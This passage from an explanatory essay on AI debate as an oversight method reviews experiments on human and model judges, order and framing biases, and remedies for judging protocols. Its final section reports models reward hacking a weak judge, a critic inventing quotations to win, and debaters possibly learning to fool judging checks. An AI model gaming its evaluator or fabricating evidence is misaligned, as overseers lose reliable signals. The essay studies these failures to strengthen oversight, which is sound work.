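People scored 69 percent without the arguments, significantly worse than the model alone, and 73 percent with them, which was not significantly different from the model. Neither test compares the two groups with each other, so these results do not show that the arguments helped. Each group gave about 380 answers, and a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored at least as well as either group.

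In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues helped people find objections for themselves. They recruited 106 freelancers to judge answers from GPT-4 about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could research the answers online. The model also gave half the participants questions that, once answered, could reveal whether its argument was sound. These questions did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

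Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people questioned a model before answering. On a test of factual knowledge, they sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly. Longer questioning may not have caused the mistakes, since people probably asked more about harder questions. But the pattern fits a strategy of answering from one's own knowledge when possible and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works while the model is usually right, but fails when people need to catch the model's mistakes.

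### Debate against a single adviser

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced each condition so that about half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Participants chose between two specific statements, read the arguments, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate and played the consultant, who defended a single answer.

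| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks from the two rows. The debate condition had 92 people and the consultancy condition had 80, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50 percent. If some of its first answers were unlucky guesses, asking again would have improved its score without any debate. But guessing alone would only bring the group back to about 50 percent, and its final accuracy was higher than that.

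Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims. Debate again helped more than consultancy. Accuracy rose by up to about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only about 5 among the sceptics. An opponent's arguments can evidently change the minds of people who start with a false belief, but in this study they were more helpful to people already inclined towards the truth.

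### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges do better in groups. In one condition, two to four people read a debate, answered separately, and then discussed it for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it, but the discussion brought no measurable improvement, with accuracy at 62 percent afterward.

The researchers then reanalysed individual answers as if the judges had voted. With simple voting, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent, the best result for people in the experiment. Voting produced larger gains than discussion, but simple voting ended at almost the same accuracy as discussion.

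Arithmetic may explain most of the difference in gains. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

Across the debate and discussion conditions, individuals were right about 47 percent of the time before the debate and 61 percent after it. A majority of three would, by the formula, be right about 45 percent of the time before and 66 percent after, so a gain of 14 points for individuals becomes a gain of about 21 for the group. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it improves accuracy if the debate has pushed most of them towards the truth and reduces it otherwise.

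Discussion among language models can be worse than voting because judges in the minority are more likely to change their answers, even when they are right. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, these rates were 54 and 5 percent, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers at least as readily as wrong ones. But in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

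Debate itself raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop just short of significance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell from 13 to 8 percent after the debate when it was instructed to hold a false general belief. This looks like the biased assimilation that Lord and colleagues found in people, but the model may only have been following its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, under similar instructions, improved from 4 to 20 percent.

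### The critic's first message

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined how much of an opponent's contribution comes from its first objection. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the first model's answer and argument.

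The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. The critic raised this score, which is out of 100, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second independent adviser, but this did not help as much.

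In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, so it had little to offer. It also seems to have discouraged the judge from checking answers itself. In one of these pairs, the judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's view instead. An opponent's objections can therefore replace a judge's own thinking as well as add to it.

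Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that the later rebuttals might still be useful in training. The problems they used also had answers that a computer could check. A single objection may settle a programming question by showing an input on which the code fails. An objection rarely settles a moral argument that way, and the reply to it may matter more.

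### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a judge's own counterarguments with a debater's. Recchia and colleagues come closest. They supplied arguments for both answers in one experiment and helped people find their own objections in the other. But the two experiments used different models, participants and amounts of time, so we cannot tell from their results which method works better.

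In a direct test, judges would read an argument for one answer to a factual question and give a first verdict. The argument would support the right answer half the time. Each judge would then spend the same amount of time in one of five groups.

| Group | Task before the final verdict |
|---|---|
| Control | Reread the argument |
| Own objections | Write objections to it |
| Another judge's objections | Read what someone in the second group wrote |
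| A debater's objections | Read objections from an AI debater |
| Both | Write objections, then read the debater's |

The second and third groups would consider the same objections, so comparing them would show whether producing an objection oneself matters. The third and fourth groups would both read someone else's objections. If the experimenters did not reveal who wrote them, comparing these groups would show whether the debater's objections were better. The experimenters could tell another group that the debater gains only by winning, to test whether knowing this makes people more careful or just more dismissive.

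Judges should change their minds when the argument is wrong and keep them when it is right, so the experiment needs a measure that covers both:

*discernment = share rejecting the argument when it is wrong − share rejecting it when it is right*

Suppose the control group rejects 50 percent of wrong arguments and 30 percent of right ones. Its discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 20 points. If writing their own objections raises people's rates to 65 and 45 percent, they have become more doubtful but no better at judging, because the difference is still 20 points. If reading a debater's objections instead raises the control rates to 70 and 35 percent, discernment rises to 35 points. An experiment in which each judge answers one question would need about 370 judges per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in overall accuracy from 55 to 65 percent.

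The same groups could then judge questions of value, where discernment has no meaning because nobody knows which arguments are wrong. They would read fixed speeches from both sides, half the judges reading them in each order, and state which side they favoured. They would then receive objections to that side. The order gap in the final verdicts would show how much each kind of objection reduced the order effect. It could also reveal objections that are too persuasive. If the gap began at +20 points and every judge switched sides, it would end at −20.

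## What a debate protocol could build into judging

In every debate, the judge sees an opponent's objections. The organisers can also build in most of the other remedies that psychologists have tried, and many need only a sentence of instructions or an extra screen. The table compares these remedies, and its column on debate judges covers people or models who decided between two AI debaters.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Bias it can increase | Evidence | Tested on debate judges? | Cost |
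|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing an opponent | Reliance on prior expectations | Reliance on the critic instead of one's own checking | Good for people, mixed for models | Yes | A second debater |
| Simultaneous openings | The second speaker's extra chance to reply | None known | Fair; accuracy was similar in both formats | Yes, on models | Replies start a round later |
| Both speaking orders | The average order effect | None, but it leaves each judge's bias in place | Strong, since it is arithmetic | Used as a precaution | At least two judges per debate |
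| Warning to suspend judgment | Primacy | Recency | Weak | No | One sentence |
| Accountability announced first, to a reviewer with unknown views | Primacy, overconfidence | Dilution, attraction effect | Fair, mostly small studies of students | No | Some interviews |
| No interim verdict | Recency | Primacy, if attention fades | Mixed | No | No scores after each speech |
| Deleting irrelevant points | Dilution | The judge's own bias about what matters | Limited | No | A few minutes per debate |
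| Restating the question in the other frame | Framing effects | Bias towards one moral view, if the descriptions differ in substance | Fair when people read both frames | No | A neutral writer |
| Considering the opposite | Biased assimilation, anchoring, overconfidence | The reverse bias, through overcorrection | Good for estimates, weak for verdicts | No | One question |
| Showing judges their own conflicts | Contradictory choices | The influence of whoever points out the conflict | Fair, mostly on gambles | No | Several related verdicts per judge |
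| Checklists | Overlooking relevant factors | Mechanical judging | Indirect, from medicine | No | A few minutes per debate |

Researchers have tried giving debate judges an opposing debater, changing how the debaters write, and changing how the judge receives the speeches. The evidence for the other remedies comes from studies of judgments about murder cases, used cars, gambles and medical treatments. Most of that evidence concerns consistency rather than accuracy, so a remedy that worked as well on debate judges might not make them right more often.

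The remedies differ in how much they depend on the judge. Presenting the arguments in both orders works even when judges are tired or careless, and it cancels primacy and recency equally well. An instruction works only if judges follow it, and it can make them overcorrect.

A remedy for one bias can also worsen another. Accountability can increase dilution, so a step that removes irrelevant facts matters more when judges are accountable. A warning to suspend judgment can make recency worse, so organisers should leave it out unless they have measured a primacy effect in their own judges.

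### Writing the openings at the same time

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a city should require cyclists to wear helmets. If both write their openings at the same time, neither can shape its case around the other's. The debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) presented their arguments simultaneously in every round. Simultaneous arguments also prevent the problem in *When Order Matters*, where the first agent to speak influenced everything the others said.

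*When Order Matters* describes an experiment by Zhang and others in which agents formed their views independently, yet the views that appeared later in the text still had more influence on the outcome. The organisers therefore also need to vary which opening the judge reads first.

A simultaneous last round lets each side make a new claim that the other has no chance to answer. Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the rebuttals in their detective debates, and the same rule would help here.

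### What both orders can and cannot do

Half of the judges should read side A's argument first, and half should read side B's first. Suppose A wins 65 percent of verdicts when its argument comes first and 45 percent when it comes second. A would usually win if the organisers always put it first and usually lose if they always put it second. Splitting the judges evenly between the two orders gives A 55 percent of verdicts, and the organisers can no longer decide the outcome by choosing an order.

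With only two judges, one for each order, the organisers might hope that a disagreement would reveal an order effect. It would reveal almost nothing. The chance that the two judges disagree is:

*with the order effect: 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 51.5 percent*

*with no order effect: 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5 percent*

If an organiser thought these two possibilities equally likely, seeing one disagreement would raise their estimate of the chance of an order effect to 51 percent. If each judge had chosen the side they read first, the estimate would rise to 59 percent.

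The organisers would need about 93 judges per order to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 20-point gap at the usual significance level. They could measure the average gap about as well by spreading the judges over 93 debates, with one judge per order in each, though gaps in opposite directions on different questions could then cancel out.

Cancelling the order effect does not make the verdicts accurate. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in the example when A's answer is right and when it is wrong.

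| Order | A is right | A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 65% | 35% |
| A always second | 45% | 55% |
| Each order half the time | 55% | 45% |

If A is wrong, presenting both orders gives fewer correct verdicts than always putting A second. Adding judges while balancing the order makes a wrong verdict more likely. A majority of 186 judges, half in each order, would choose A about nine times in ten. Balancing the order is still sensible, because organisers who don't know the answer can't know which order would favour it.

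Panels of model judges have a further problem, because their members tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models that compared pairs of answers. Swapping the positions of the answers changed the verdict 32 percent of the time for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12 to 15 percent of the time for stronger models from MiniMax. Within panels made from a single model, the correlation between the judges' errors was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 and about 0.7 for MiniMax. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth:

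*number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)*

Seven Qwen3 judges are worth about one independent judge, and seven MiniMax judges about 1.4, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent either. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about debates before human juries, Voudouris likewise says that juries help when their members make different mistakes but can amplify a bias that the members share.

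An organiser with only one judge could swap the order of the sides between rounds. Carro and colleagues did something similar when panels of model judges discussed a debate. They showed the panel's second set of messages in the reverse order of the first, so every judge had the same average position. In a two-round debate between two sides, however, this would give one side both the first word and the last.

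### From the announcement to the verdict

Before the judge reads anything, the organisers can announce that a reviewer will ask how the judge weighed the two cases, without saying what the reviewer thinks of helmet laws. The reviewer's views are easy to keep secret once, but harder to hide after ten reviews by the same person. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) suggest that three experienced judges from elsewhere visit an American court every two years, read some of its recent rulings and comment on them. A debate's organisers could likewise draw reviewers from a large, changing pool, so that judges have little chance to learn any one reviewer's views.

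Having to give reasons does not improve every kind of judgment. Guthrie and colleagues cite an experiment by McMackin and Slovic in which giving reasons improved people's estimates of the length of the Amazon but made them worse at judging which advertisements others would prefer. A moral verdict may resemble both tasks, so accountability could help with the facts about helmets but less with the choice between safety and freedom.

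The judge then reads the whole debate and gives one verdict at the end. The participants in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also chose an answer before the debate, and their accuracy still rose. An early commitment doesn't make a debate useless, but every participant made one, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have improved more without it.

A confidence rating with the final verdict is worth collecting. Carro and colleagues found that participants answered correctly 61 percent of the time after a debate, and 74 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. AISI asks whether giving confident judgments more weight would improve training. That seems reasonable for factual questions like those in Carro's study, but on the helmet law a high rating may only mean that the judge feels strongly.

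Next, someone removes the irrelevant points. Suppose B has mentioned that the mayor who proposed the law doesn't own a bicycle. The judge could strike this out, but will already have read it. Guthrie and colleagues propose dividing such work between two people. In one of their experiments, an absurd $10 million demand during settlement talks influenced the damages that judges awarded. They suggest that one judge manage the talks and another set the damages, so that the second never hears the demand.

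In a debate, an editor could protect the judge from irrelevant points by removing them from the transcript. But an editor who thinks personal freedom is irrelevant to road safety could decide a debate on helmet laws by cutting every argument about freedom. To guard against this, the organisers could give some judges the full transcript and compare their verdicts with those of judges who read the edited one.

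Padding dilutes people's judgments, but some model judges prefer the padded answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a score of 0.55 for this preference in the small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. An editor who removed padding before the judge saw it would be useful for both human and model judges.

The organisers then restate the question in whichever frame the debaters left out. If both debaters have argued about the three deaths a year that the law would prevent, the restatement adds the seven that would still happen. A neutral writer has to do this after the debate, when it is clear which descriptions the debaters used. The writer should supply missing numbers but stay out of disputes over moral descriptions, such as whether the law protects cyclists or coerces them.

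Just before the verdict, the protocol could have the judge imagine that the same evidence had supported the other side. For example, a judge convinced by debater A's figures from a single hospital, which showed that helmets make a difference, would ask whether one hospital would have been enough if the figures had shown no difference. Asking one question like this is safer than requiring a list of objections, which can backfire.

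Showing judges where their own verdicts conflict comes last because it requires more than one verdict. Suppose a judge rejects the helmet law as interference but has approved a seat belt law. The judge sees both verdicts together and may change either one, or keep both and explain the difference. One difference may well be that a helmet law would lead some people to give up cycling, while few would give up driving because of seat belts. A neutral organiser, not a debater, should present the conflict.

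Each of these steps adds little to the work of judging, but together they add a lot. If reading a debate takes ten minutes and the extra steps take five, a judge can give four verdicts an hour instead of six. If each debate also needs two judges, that is two debates per hour of judging instead of six. AISI lists as an open question whether more time for reflection helps or hurts, given that it leaves less training data.

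### Checklists

Organisers could combine several of these steps in a checklist that the judge completes before deciding. Guthrie and colleagues think court judges rely too much on intuition and recommend checklists for them. With a checklist, judges don't have to rely on memory and are less likely to skip a relevant factor. Courts already use similar tests, such as the four factors American judges consider when deciding whether a defendant's right to a speedy trial has been violated.

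Liu and colleagues write that such measures have made decisions more uniform across judges. *Blinking on the Bench*, however, presents them as proposals, and the direct evidence comes from medicine. In a study of children's doctors, an online reminder system reduced the share of unsafe diagnostic plans from 45.2 to 32.7 percent.

Two of the experiments on judges give some indirect support. In one, judges read about a case that had gone to appeal and said which outcome had been most likely beforehand. Of those who learned that the appeal court had upheld the decision, 82 percent chose that outcome, compared with 28 percent of those who learned that it had set the decision aside. In the other, judges decided whether the police had good enough grounds to search a car. Of those who did not know what the search would find, 24 percent said yes, compared with 28 percent of those who knew it had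 turned up drugs and a gun. That difference could be due to chance.

Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on police searches made the judges think carefully. But they also point out that the judges made a prediction in the first experiment and a ruling in the second, which could explain the difference just as well.

Judges may apply a checklist mechanically or look at only a few of its factors, as they seem to do in trademark cases. If factors overlap, judges can also count the same consideration twice, which can decide the result on a question of value. For example, if a checklist for the helmet debate listed both "personal freedom" and "the right to take risks", B's main argument would get two lines and A's might get only one.

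Liu and colleagues suggest asking debate judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, though they say this needs testing. Their list is less likely to favour one moral view, because it concerns how well each side argued. Organisers could design the screen so that judges can't enter a verdict until they have completed the list, although judges might still fill in every line without thinking about it.

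### Tolerating a few unknown errors

All these remedies would leave some mistakes. In the UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) therefore looks for a debate protocol that is safe even when human judges are sometimes wrong. The post assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

In this protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Their debate leads to smaller questions that a human answers. Bob may mark some kinds of question, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and change the human's answers to them however he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument did not depend on any group of answers that small, so human errors within the limit can't explain her win. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives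 every such set of changes.

This protection can also make true statements lose. If ε is 1 percent and there are 10,000 possible questions, Bob can overrule 100 answers. An argument that rests on five answers would fail if Bob chose those five. A commenter on the post worried that the questions relevant to any one debate might always be so small a share of the total that Bob could overrule them all. That objection assumes Bob chooses after he learns what the debate is about.

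Bob's choice is also too large to write down, since it covers every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, afresh each time, whether to overrule an answer. The organisers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. But the copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy before the debate began, which may be very hard.

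Systematic bias weakens the assumption that judges make few errors, partly because debaters can seek out the questions that judges get wrong. Suppose people get 1 percent of the questions they normally meet wrong, and all of these are choices between a certain loss and a gamble. If trained debaters worded half of their questions like this, the human would be wrong half the time. Irving recognises this problem and distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters would produce. The organisers can observe the debaters' questions, but they still have to assume that judges answer nearly all of them correctly.

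The other difficulty is that an order effect can influence verdicts on every question instead of ruining a few. On a question with a right answer, a 20-point order gap means that at least 20 percent of judges would give a different verdict in the other order. Each of them must be wrong in one of the two orders. With both orders equally common, at least 10 percent of single verdicts are wrong:

*share of wrong verdicts ≥ order gap ÷ 2*

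Wei Dai asked under the post how anyone could check ε without knowing the right answers. Measuring the order gap is a partial check, because a gap can show that ε is too low, but a gap of zero can't show that it is high enough. To choose ε in practice, Irving proposes raising it until the method stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it slightly. He admits that this sets ε according to what is competitive rather than what is safe.

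His protocol is meant for errors in unknown places, and he hopes other methods can deal with errors in known places. Order and framing effects are largely known, so it makes sense to reduce them first with the remedies in the table and use the protocol for whatever remains.

### Debaters trained against the judge

A procedure that works on fixed speeches may stop working once debaters are trained to win under it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what debaters learn from a weaker judge. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic, arguing that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged whether the answer was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge assessed the solver's answer without hearing from a critic.

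Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the later part of training, nearly all its answers included comments that imitated the judge. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with rewards based on an answer key. Debate therefore helped mainly by letting training continue without ruining the results. This matters most when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

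These good results depended on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, a word limit may leave the critic unable to explain a subtle mistake.

Asking the critic to be honest did not work. Some instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and others told it to make the strongest case against them. Because training rewarded the critic only for winning, it ended up behaving the same way under both, often quibbling over the wording of the problem. Instructions to avoid padding or misleading frames would probably fail for the same reason, so organisers should enforce these rules with limits and penalties.

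Debaters could also adapt to the remedies. If the judge removes irrelevant points, they could learn to make such points look relevant. If the judge uses a checklist to see whether each side answered its opponent's best objection, they could learn to say that they had. If the judge has to imagine the sides swapped, they could learn to choose arguments that sound equally fair from either side, which might improve the debate. The experiment does not show whether debaters would do any of this, because its judge used none of these remedies and all its questions had right answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions of value.

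Keeping the solver's chance to reply to the critic would give the judge some protection against false claims. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge and no reply.

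Organisers can also look for signs that debaters are learning to exploit the judge, even without an answer key. They could measure the order gap and the frame gap regularly during training and treat a growing gap as a warning. This check would miss tricks that work equally well in both orders and both frames. To catch some of those, they could keep a separate group of judges who use a different procedure and whose verdicts never affect training. If a debater's success rises with the training judges but not with the separate group, it has probably learned to suit the training judges' procedure instead of arguing better.
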